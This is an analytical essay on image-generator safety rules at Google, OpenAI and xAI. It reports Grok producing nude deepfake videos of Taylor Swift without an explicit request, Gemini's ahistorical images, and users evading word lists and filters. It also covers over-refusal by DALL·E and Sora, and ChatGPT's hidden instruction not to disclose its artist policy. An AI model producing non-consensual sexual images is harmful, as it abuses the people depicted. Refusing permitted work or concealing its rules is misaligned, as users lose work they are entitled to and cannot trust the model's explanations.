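A better output filter could have blocked the pictures in which Copilot Designer added women in underwear to a car accident. Nothing in Gemini's picture of an Asian man in colonial dress would have justified blocking it, since the same picture would be acceptable if it showed an actor in a play. Detecting the error would have required comparing the picture with the request and knowing who signed the Declaration of Independence.

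The correction varied the people in the pictures, as Google had built it to do, and no user had to trick it. The nearest parallel is Stable Diffusion 2.0, where a filter against pornography seems to have spoiled pictures of ordinary bodies. In both cases the developer created a new problem while preventing a real one. Google couldn't simply remove the correction, because the monotonous pictures would return.

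Google's written policy was of little use here because it has no rule about historical accuracy. Raghavan later set a standard in the post, writing that people who ask for a specific type of person or a particular historical context should get what they asked for.

### Bias, haste or a hard problem

Many conservatives saw the pictures as proof of political bias. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson accused Google of building a pro-diversity bias into Gemini. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees blamed a culture that put the ideology of diversity above excellence. The people Solana interviewed described colleagues who were afraid to object. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accused Google of timidity, arguing that technology companies had long been sensitive to accusations of bias.

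These critics have a point about the correction's purpose, since somebody at Google had to decide which groups the pictures should show more often, and that is partly a political choice. A political motive would also explain why the complaints were mostly about missing white people. But it is a poor explanation for the picture of an Asian woman in a Nazi German uniform, which offended people of every political persuasion, and it doesn't explain why the Post's reporter got white people six times.

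Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, thought the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. He told Platformer that Google's staff "probably weren't given resources" to do it "correctly in the time available". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the variety of people in Gemini's pictures a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'*, 2024). NPR (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more testing.

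Asking for a picture of the founding fathers is such an obvious test that Gemini's failure suggests Google either tested carelessly or decided to launch anyway. Solana reports that the team was warned about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, more testing would not have been enough, because somebody also had to act on the results.

The most sympathetic explanation is that variety and accuracy are hard to combine. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They couldn't include Gemini because Google had switched off its ability to generate pictures of people. Their test has 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants and listing the races or genders involved. A language model compiled the lists using Wikipedia, and two people checked 130 entries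 and found more than 90 percent of them correct.

The researchers asked for pictures of each group, with and without a phrase calling for diversity, and used a classifier to label the faces. One of their scores counts how many of seven racial groups a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it scores five out of seven, or 71 percent. Asking DALL·E 3 for diverse racial groups lowered its average score from 64.9 to 56.6 percent. Its pictures showed about 1.3 more groups than had taken part without the phrase, and 2.0 more with it.

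Then Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who had taken part and add that information to the instructions. With the request for diversity kept, the score rose to 68.6 percent, higher than it had been without either addition. So a blunt request for diversity does reduce accuracy, but much of the loss comes from omitting the history. That supports Willner's view that Google's problem was difficult but solvable. But the study appeared in July 2024, after Google had released Gemini's pictures of people in February.

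### OpenAI's test for ahistorical pictures

OpenAI published a narrower test in March 2025, when it released the image generator built into GPT-4o. The test used prompts that don't mention race or gender but whose subject determines both, such as the founding fathers. OpenAI reported that the people's attributes matched the expected ones 92 percent of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97 percent with the GPT-4o generator.

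The test concerns demographic attributes, so a picture can score well and still be historically wrong. A white founder with a wristwatch, for example, would presumably pass. The test also doesn't penalize the generator for drawing a Black founding father when a user explicitly asks for one, because OpenAI wants it to obey such requests even when the result is inaccurate. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts. It said that the new generator had "saturated" the test, so the score will be of little use for measuring later improvements.

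A generator that drew everyone as a white man would do very well on the founding fathers, so the score is more informative alongside OpenAI's measurements of variety. When a prompt asked for one person without specifying race, DALL·E 3 showed a white person 90 percent of the time and the GPT-4o generator 67 percent. The share of prompts that produced people of more than one race across twenty attempts rose from 52 percent with DALL·E 3 to 85 percent with the GPT-4o generator. The newer generator therefore improved both variety on open-ended prompts and accuracy on specific ones, which is what Google had wanted from Gemini.

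### The return of people

Hassabis said on 26 February 2024 that Gemini's pictures of people would return in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* didn't announce their return until late August, six months later. The pictures would come from a new generator, Imagen 3, and at first only paying users writing in English would get them. Google still excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of children, and very gory, violent or sexual scenes. It credited technical improvements, better tests and "clear product principles", but it published no figures for historical accuracy and didn't say what it had done with the correction for variety.

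Free users had to wait until early 2025 to make pictures of people. Li found in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that the feature worked on only some of the American accounts 9to5Google checked, and the technology writer Tess Ryan dates the change to February. Google had also excluded Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area from all image generation, according to an early version of its help page. By April 2026, Google no longer listed those exclusions in *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, where it invited people to see themselves with different hairstyles. Users under 18 still couldn't make pictures with a personal account, although Google had opened the feature to school accounts of all ages in December 2025 (Google, 2025).

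### Stereotypes in Google's newer generators

Google's newer generators seem to have the old problem again. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Nano Banana Pro, when asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa, nearly always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children. Nothing in that request implies that the volunteer is white, so a correction makes sense for this kind of prompt.

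In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) measured the tendency on a larger scale, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana model. The model generated 400 pictures from each of four prompts for a photorealistic person, which were worded slightly differently, with phrases such as "a human being" and "someone". A classifier labelled 95.9 percent of the 1,600 people as white, and none as Black or Asian. Given that sample size, the true share of people the classifier would label as Black is probably below 0.2 percent for these prompts. Almost 94 percent of the people were women.

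OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 did no better on race. Of the people it generated, 96.9 percent were white, but 71 percent were men. The wording of the prompt could reverse the gender majority, as "a human being" produced a man 99 percent of the time, while "someone" produced a woman 72.5 percent of the time.

The racial labels may exaggerate the uniformity of Google's pictures. Balestri also measured skin colour and found that the people in Gemini's pictures had darker and more varied skin than those in OpenAI's, so the classifier may have labelled some people with medium skin tones as white. Make-up and warm lighting could account for part of the difference.

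Balestri reached both models through developer services, not through the Gemini or ChatGPT apps. Google's 2024 correction belonged to the Gemini app, which Raghavan described as separate from the underlying models, so the app might still add variety that Balestri's test couldn't detect. Sending the same four prompts through the app 400 times each would show whether it does. Adding a prompt for a German soldier of 1943 would show whether the app now leaves variety out where it would be historically false.

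## OpenAI relaxes its rules: the GPT-4o image generator and Sora 2, 2025

When Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024, it still excluded realistic pictures of identifiable people. OpenAI dropped a similar ban on 25 March 2025, when it released the image generator built into GPT-4o. The new rules allowed several things that OpenAI's DALL·E generators had refused. In September OpenAI released a video generator, Sora 2, and within three weeks it had to tighten the rules on dead celebrities and copyrighted characters.

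### The rules for DALL·E

In spring 2022 OpenAI let a limited number of people, chosen because it trusted them, try DALL·E 2 and asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote in May that these users had made over 3 million pictures. OpenAI's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the pictures downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations, or roughly 450 pictures at most.

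At the end of June OpenAI began to let users share images with realistic faces, as long as the faces weren't those of real people. *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a notice on the company's user forum, said two new safeguards made this possible. DALL·E would reject uploaded pictures with realistic faces, and it would refuse to depict any public figure, not just prominent politicians as before. Motherboard reported that both measures were meant to prevent deepfakes. One forum user asked whether the ban covered dead public figures such as Napoleon and Elvis Presley. The notice didn't specify, and OpenAI ran into considerable trouble over the same question three years later.

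In July 2022, OpenAI opened DALL·E to a million people. Its announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), described a content policy that banned all violent, adult and political pictures, including any political cartoon. OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading faces in September, according to Gizmodo, but kept its ban on public figures.

OpenAI enforced that ban in four ways for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. ChatGPT refused some requests, a word list caught particular names, the prompt rewriter removed others, and an output filter checked images for famous faces. An early version had sometimes drawn celebrities the user hadn't named, for instance when asked for a famous pop star. The rewriter could change a request for Nelson Mandela in a superhero costume to one for a respected elderly Black politician in the same costume, so the picture showed someone else.

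OpenAI tested these measures on 500 prompts from early users that seemed likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of the prompts, and the image tool refused another 29 percent. Only about 0.7 percent produced a picture of a public figure, while over a third produced a picture of something or someone else. The ban worked well, but it treated a harmless drawing of a president on a skateboard the same as a fake photograph of that president taking a bribe.

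According to its system card, DALL·E 3 also refused to imitate living artists. ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which The Decoder published, were stricter. They ruled out any artist who had produced work within the last 100 years, and gave as examples Pablo Picasso, who died in 1973, and Frida Kahlo, who died in 1954. ChatGPT was supposed to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, an art movement and a medium, and not to mention the policy. Yet OpenAI's system card included a Picasso-inspired cat. Users who had read only the published rule could not have known why a request for Picasso failed.

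### What changed on 25 March 2025

The biggest change was that OpenAI stopped blocking pictures of adults merely because they were famous, and gave them the same protection as anyone whose photograph a user uploaded. It still tried to block pictures of them that were erotic or broke its rules on violence, hate or illegal activity, and it still blocked realistic pictures of famous children. Public figures who didn't want to appear could opt out. OpenAI said the old approach had prevented useful pictures for "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

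An opt-out requires the person depicted to act. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted in April that users had already made large numbers of pictures of public figures, and that politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or not heard that they could. An opt-out also makes most sense for people the generator can draw from their names alone. A list of names would do little to stop users from making pictures of anyone else from an uploaded photograph.

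OpenAI's rule on hateful symbols now depended on context. Users could generate a swastika in a critical, educational or neutral setting, provided the picture didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist cause. A history teacher could generate a picture of a Nazi rally for a worksheet, but a neo-Nazi might like the same picture, and the image alone wouldn't show what it was for.

OpenAI also allowed more violence in fiction and art, although it kept some limits on realistic gore. DALL·E 2's policy had banned all violent content. OpenAI acknowledged that the line between creative and harmful violence was hard to draw and said it had chosen a "more permissive approach" to such cases than it had taken with DALL·E.

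OpenAI also changed how the model handled edits to people's bodies and faces. The model had been refusing requests to make someone in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian. OpenAI decided that these refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. That is a fair point, and such a refusal would annoy an illustrator who wanted a heavier character. But the old refusals may have been about the editing rather than the trait, since people do alter photographs of classmates and colleagues to mock them, including by changing their weight or eye shape.

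OpenAI kept its rule against imitating living artists, but the rule didn't cover studios. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work. The distinction was odd, because a studio's style is often mainly that of one or two people who work there.

The rules for pictures of children were strict. At launch ChatGPT would not edit a realistic picture of a child, though it could generate one from a text request. OpenAI enforced this with a classifier that sorted uploads by whether they showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, it recognised 97 percent of the realistic children. It was much worse with adults, missing 22 percent of them, and a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to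 treat doubtful cases as children, so ChatGPT might well have refused to edit a photograph of a young-looking adult.

### Why OpenAI relaxed the rules

Joanne Jang, who had written the 2022 post about faces, was by then in charge of model behaviour at OpenAI. She explained the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), a post on her own newsletter. She wrote that the company was moving "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach that aimed to prevent real-world harm.

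She thought that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because they are bad at predicting what people will make. After each launch, users had found good uses that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. She also thought staff gave too much weight to imagined disasters and too little to ordinary pleasures. They would ask whether anyone really needed better memes when memes could hurt people. She considered this the wrong question because it weighed every small benefit against the worst case. Refusals also have downsides, which are hard to see because nobody can point to a picture that was never made.

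A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose OpenAI replaces a complete ban on some kind of picture with a filter. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests that the filter stops, and f the share of harmless requests it refuses by mistake. If a harmless picture does an amount of good B and a harmful one does an amount of harm H, the filter is better than the ban when

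(1 − h) × (1 − f) × B > h × (1 − r) × H

A filter might stop 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the others. If one request in 100 is harmful, this filter is better than a blanket ban unless a harmful picture does more than about 940 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. Relying on the filter seems reasonable for pictures of politicians on skateboards, but it is a terrible choice for sexual deepfakes, which OpenAI continued to ban outright. If the filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests, the figure rises to about 9,400, so a company with better filters can defend looser rules. Jang cited OpenAI's "more precise technical levers" as one reason for the change.

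But the calculation adds together the users' enjoyment and the harm done to the people in the pictures, even though these are mostly different people.

The Decoder suspected other motives. Grok 3 let users make pictures with almost no restrictions, which put pressure on OpenAI to keep up. American politics had also turned against content moderation, and AI companies were being pushed to be "less woke". OpenAI had a commercial reason too, as the new generator had brought a rush of new users to ChatGPT, according to UTS.

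Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was sympathetic to Jang's post. He recalled that when only OpenAI had models worth using, San Francisco's values seemed to be imposed on the whole world. He thought competition from other companies' models had ended this, but he still found it reassuring that the leading company was relaxing its approach.

Jang's account and The Decoder's are compatible. Rivals and politics may explain why OpenAI acted in early 2025, and her reasons may explain which rules it changed. A company that only wanted to match Grok probably would not have kept its ban on living artists' styles or refused to edit pictures of children. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each motive mattered. Little prevented the company from acting on any of them. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of how AI companies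 moderate content, notes that the law had offered little guidance until recently and that the companies had been writing their own policies.

### Pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli

Within two days of the launch, social media was full of family photographs, memes and film stills that ChatGPT had redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. A Ghibli version of a *Lord of the Rings* trailer went viral. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

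The rule on studio styles was meant to allow this, even if it looked like a way around the rule on living artists. The Ghibli style owes a great deal to Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and was still alive. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse a request that named Miyazaki but accept one that named Studio Ghibli, though the pictures would be nearly the same. In practice it sometimes refused the second request too, citing copyright, which The Decoder thought was contrary to OpenAI's intentions. The enforced policy was therefore in places stricter than the written one, which many artists thought was too lax on this point.

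People soon posted Ghibli versions of tragedies such as the September 11 attacks and the assassination of President Kennedy, in soft colours and with large-eyed figures. Many viewers found these callous. But a cartoon of the burning towers probably didn't break OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI allowed violence in art and was mainly concerned with realistic gore, and such a picture doesn't praise the attackers. Microsoft's rule against depicting terrorism would have prohibited it.

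The Kennedy pictures came closer to breaking the rules, because OpenAI had promised particularly strong safeguards against graphic violence in pictures of real people. A cartoon of the motorcade just before the shots would presumably be allowed, but one of the wound should be blocked. These pictures mainly exploited an assumption, built into rules that focus on realism, that a cartoon is milder than a photograph. In this case the gentle style was what made the pictures offensive.

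On 27 March the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture on X. It showed a woman crying as an immigration officer handcuffed her. She was a real person, a Dominican citizen with a drug trafficking conviction whom the authorities had arrested for deportation. When people objected, a White House official replied that both the arrests and the memes would continue.

The picture itself is easy to defend under OpenAI's rules. It contains no gore, nudity or hateful symbol, and news photographers take pictures of arrests every day. But OpenAI's usage policies at the time prohibited sharing its products' output to bully or harass people, and a government that publishes a cartoon of a weeping prisoner to amuse its supporters could reasonably be accused of that. The White House would have answered that it was publicising law enforcement, which is political speech, and OpenAI had relaxed its rules partly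 to permit such speech. Whether the picture was harassment depends on who published it and why, and ChatGPT made it before anyone published it.

### Bullying that only the target can see

OpenAI had anticipated part of this in its March system card, where it conceded that users might bully someone in ways that would "only be apparent to the intended recipient". The card gave no example, but suppose a girl once fainted during a swimming lesson at school, and her classmates keep sending her pictures of cheerful cartoon fish. Each picture would pass any filter, and a moderator who looked at all of them would not recognize the bullying.

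A better filter can't fix this, because it has to treat a bully and a friend alike if they supply the same prompt and get the same picture. OpenAI mentioned a related difficulty in telling bullying apart from self-deprecating jokes. A man who asks ChatGPT to make him fatter in a photograph for his birthday card sends the same request as a colleague who wants to humiliate him.

The new rule on physical traits made this kind of bullying easier. The old refusals were clumsy and blocked harmless requests like the birthday card, but they had also stopped some of these edits. OpenAI's remedy was to let people report abuse through its help centre and to adjust its safeguards as it learned of new problems. Reporting relies on the target knowing that the picture came from ChatGPT, finding the help centre and explaining the joke to a stranger, all after the picture has already hurt them.

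By contrast, millions of people saw the White House picture, and they disagreed about whether it was cruel.

### Sora 2 at launch

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which made short videos with sound, along with an iPhone app where users could scroll through each other's clips, as on TikTok. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) described rules for depicting real people that were much stricter than those for still pictures. Users could not generate public figures from text. They could use a real person's likeness only if that person had opted in through a feature called cameo, which also let people limit how others could use their likeness. OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people and blocked all video uploads.

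In March, OpenAI let ChatGPT make pictures of living celebrities unless they opted out, but in September it required them to opt in before Sora could make videos of them. OpenAI presumably reversed the default because a convincing video with a voice can do more damage than a picture.

Copyrighted characters, by contrast, were allowed by default. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told studios and talent agencies that their characters could appear in Sora unless the owners objected. The system card said that Sora didn't support videos of public figures and made no exception for the dead, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that Sora refused to depict Martin Luther King Jr. But OpenAI told reporters that it did allow historical figures.

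Users immediately took advantage of both openings. 404 Media found videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi costume and the Pokémon character Pikachu committing crimes. Other users made clips of dead celebrities. One showed King making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, and another showed him fighting fellow civil rights leader Malcolm X. The actor Robin Williams appeared so often that his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her the videos. King's daughter Bernice made the same request about videos of her father.

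Sora's users could put a famous character in a video without any trick because OpenAI had decided to allow it, whereas the people who made the Kirby pictures had to get around Microsoft's word list. The offensive part was what users had the character do. A Nazi SpongeBob is probably satire or silliness and might pass as a neutral use of a hateful symbol, but the character's owner is unlikely to see it that way.

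The clip of King making monkey noises, by contrast, used a racist insult against a Black man, and Sora's safeguards against hate should have stopped it. According to the system card, the safety models examined video frames, descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio. They may have missed the insult because monkey noises contain no words to transcribe and the frames would have shown a man giving a speech.

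OpenAI's published test results covered nudity, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, extremism and hate. External testers also looked at the use of people's likenesses. None of the published categories measured how easily people could use Sora to ridicule someone who had died or to put a copyrighted character in an offensive scene, and the public noticed these problems first.

### The reversals of October 2025

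OpenAI gave way on copyright first. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman wrote that the company would give rights-holders more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American film studios, said on 6 October that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the studios'. By then many users were complaining that Sora refused almost everything they asked for.

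An owner who has never heard of the form counts as agreeing under an opt-out and as refusing under an opt-in. Neither is accurate, but only the opt-out lets strangers put the owner's character in a Nazi uniform until the owner objects. The UTS comment about politicians who hadn't opted out of ChatGPT's pictures applies equally to small studios and illustrators.

On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. They referred to "disrespectful depictions" of King. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Estates and other authorised representatives could now ask the company to exclude someone from Sora.

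This was another opt-out, so it protected people with active estates. King's is well organised and has long defended his image and speeches, but a murdered teenager whose photograph was once in the news may have parents and no estate. The new rule also didn't resolve the conflict between families' wishes and free speech. Always deferring to families would spare King's children the videos of him making monkey noises, but it could also let a dictator's grandchildren prevent a documentary maker from depicting him. A company could try to permit respectful or critical uses and forbid mocking ones, but then it would be deciding what people may create, which Jang had said AI companies should avoid.

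Four days later, OpenAI responded to a problem involving a living person. The actor Bryan Cranston had found his voice and likeness in Sora videos although he had never opted in. OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The written rule was clear and already gave Cranston the protection he wanted, but the filters had failed to enforce it.

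### The end of Sora

In December 2025 OpenAI seemed to have found a more durable way to handle copyrighted characters. Disney agreed to let Sora users generate many of its characters and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Users would have been able to generate Mickey Mouse, for example, under conditions Disney had negotiated.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the service used a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for business products. The app had reached the top of Apple's App Store, but Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) described warning signs from the start of the year. 9to5Google reported that the Disney agreement had also ended, and Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reported the end of a plan to add video generation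 to ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, with developers' access to end on 24 September. OpenAI gave money and computing power as its reasons and didn't mention King or SpongeBob. There is no good evidence that the offensive videos caused the closure, although they can't have helped OpenAI defend Sora. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora's videos still had no redress. The closure stopped new clips, but old ones had already spread to other sites.

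### The rules for pictures since then

OpenAI still lets ChatGPT depict public figures within limits, as it has since March 2025, but it has become stricter about pictures that could deceive people. The usage policies that took effect on 29 October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, adds that convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events violate those policies, including political, sexual or otherwise sensitive ones. The September card for Images 2.5 repeats this.

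These rules still allow an obvious cartoon of a politician but not a fake news photograph of the same politician taking a bribe. This distinction is easier to apply than a judgement about taste. It does not protect the woman in the White House picture, since nobody could mistake a Ghibli drawing for a photograph.

OpenAI's tests for Images 2.5 also suggest stricter treatment of some satire. A miscellaneous category of pictures that OpenAI wants to prevent includes religious figures, religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". In March 2025 OpenAI had named satire as one of the benefits of looser rules. It doesn't publish the exact instructions for this category, so it's unclear whether the company forbids all religious satire or only the more hostile kind.

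Enforcement has changed in a way users are less likely to notice. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 has learned to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture, while the ordinary mode attempts the forbidden picture and relies on filters to block it. This should spare users some refusals, but it also brings back a problem with DALL·E 3, whose prompt rewriter replaced Nelson Mandela with an unnamed politician. A user whose innocent request looks hostile may get a milder picture and conclude that the generator isn't very good.

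OpenAI says it has also begun to judge its safeguards more by how much harm a picture could do and less by whether the picture matches an item on a list. This fits Jang's argument, and it would allow a harmless picture that falls into a banned category. It would help less with the pictures ChatGPT made when people asked it to restore photographs they hadn't sent, which led OpenAI to add safeguards in June 2026. A picture of an invented corpse doesn't deceive or defame anyone, but people who asked for a restored photograph don't want to see one.

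### The postponed adult mode

In mid-October 2025, the same week OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting King, Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an adult mode. TechSpot reported that the mode would let verified adults generate erotica, and that Altman denied it would turn ChatGPT into a pornography generator. OpenAI first planned to launch it in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

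The adult mode would probably have made little difference to pictures. Parameter, a technology news site, reported that it would have covered only text and that explicit pictures, audio and video would have stayed off limits. This is a single, fairly minor source, but the report fits Altman's emphasis on erotica. A text-only adult mode would still have made the picture rules somewhat harder to apply, because a chat model that may write an erotic scene but not illustrate it has to make that distinction every time it writes a prompt for the image tool.

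On 25 March 2026, the day after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, the Financial Times reported that the company had indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic "Adult Mode" in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counted this as the third major reversal in a week, along with those on Sora and the Disney investment. OpenAI's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that one of them warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

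The technical obstacle was telling minors from adults. The same article reported that OpenAI's age-checking system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that error rate applied to all of them, around 12 million would have had access. OpenAI could have reduced the number by treating every user whose age was in doubt as a child, as it had done with uploaded photographs. That would have locked out many adults, though they could have shown an identity document to prove their age.

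Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. According to the Brazilian article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), the mode still had no release date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content.

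Age checks matter beyond the adult mode, because when OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025, it also promised stronger protection for users under 18. The child safety organisation Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that its guardrails didn't work as OpenAI had said they would.

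## Grok's permissive image tools and the limits imposed on them, 2025–2026

While OpenAI kept postponing an adult mode for ChatGPT, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was already selling something close to one in its chatbot, Grok. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent the pictures that embarrassed them, but xAI treated its lack of restrictions as a selling point. The image tool it gave Grok in August 2024 used a generator from the German company Black Forest Labs and readily drew politicians and cartoon characters in scenes that rival products refused to draw.

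A year later xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from text and turns them into short videos. According to *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025), Musk said it was "optimized for maximum fun". One of its four video presets was "spicy". PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that Grok itself described this preset as adding "provocative elements", and that it was unclear which safeguards applied.

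xAI's written policy was much less unusual. It forbade depicting real people in a pornographic manner, as its competitors' policies did. The company therefore had a rule against sexual pictures of real people and a button for making pictures sexual, so a lot depended on what happened when someone pressed the button on a picture of a real person.

### The "spicy" setting

Jess Weatherbed tried this in August 2025 for The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked for pictures of Swift at a music festival and got more than 30, according to Deccan Herald's *Grok Imagine creates sexually explicit visuals of Taylor Swift without user prompts*. Many already showed the singer in revealing clothes. With the "spicy" preset, the tool produced topless videos of her. Weatherbed wrote that this happened the first time she used it, without her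 "specifically asking" for nudity, in a passage quoted in RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. (RAINN is an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence.)

One test can't show how often the preset produced nudity, but it suggests that nudity wasn't rare. If only one attempt in 100 produced it, Weatherbed would have had a 1 percent chance of getting it on her first try. Ticong also mentions reports of nude or suggestive clips of other stars.

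A preset can supply content that the prompt doesn't, much as a prompt rewriter can. The generator draws its result from

p(video | picture, text, preset)

and the user controls only part of what stands to the right of the bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a festival picture turns into a nude video once in 10,000 attempts with the "normal" preset and once in two with "spicy". The user's words are the same in both cases. The 5,000-fold difference comes from the preset, whose effect the company chose.

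Headlines such as *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (Hawkinson, 2025) overstate the case slightly, because someone who presses "spicy" under a picture of a singer has asked for something at least suggestive. The pictures that Shane Jones got from Copilot Designer by typing "car accident" came closer to being unprompted. But xAI decided how far "spicy" would go, and its own policy prohibited using it on Swift in this way.

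xAI could also have prevented this easily. The people who made the Kirby pictures avoided Microsoft's banned words, but Weatherbed's prompt named one of the most famous people in the world, so ordinary software could have detected the name and disabled the preset. xAI could evidently block some pictures of named people, since PetaPixel relayed a report that Grok Imagine wouldn't depict a pregnant Donald Trump.

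Clare McGlynn, a law professor who helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that Grok's nude videos of Taylor Swift were "not misogyny by accident, it is by design" (Firstpost's *Grok's at it again*). xAI designed a button for sexual content and released it without a reliable check for real people, though nobody has shown that it wanted nude videos of Swift in particular.

### Photographs of real people on X

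Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it answers requests in public posts. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

Grok's account posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and some made the same requests with photographs of children.

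Musk's picture of himself was harmless because he had chosen to share it. Making the same edit to a stranger's photograph is abuse, but an output filter that checks only the finished picture can't distinguish the two cases. A rule against pornography doesn't cover such edits either, since a picture of a person in a bikini isn't usually considered pornography. X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, but whether content is unwanted depends on the person in the photograph, and Grok made the edits without checking for that person's consent.

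The feature's default also favoured the person making the request. In January, 35 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to xAI demanding, among other things, that it let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*. Such a control could resemble OpenAI's opt-out for public figures and would have a further weakness, because the person who posts a photograph is often not the person in it.

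*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early January post from Grok's account saying that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The post is no better as evidence than ChatGPT's explanation of the scene it had invented, even though it reads like a company's admission.

### How many pictures there were

The two best estimates of how many sexualised pictures Grok produced come from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an organisation that studies online abuse. At the Times, Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 pictures that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out those showing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked some of the results. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised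 pictures of women.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, to be sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That works out to about 3 million sexualised pictures of women, men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was just under 2 million, so the two estimates are closer than the totals suggest.

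Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. CCDH is therefore hardly neutral, though the Times reached a similar figure for women with its own method.

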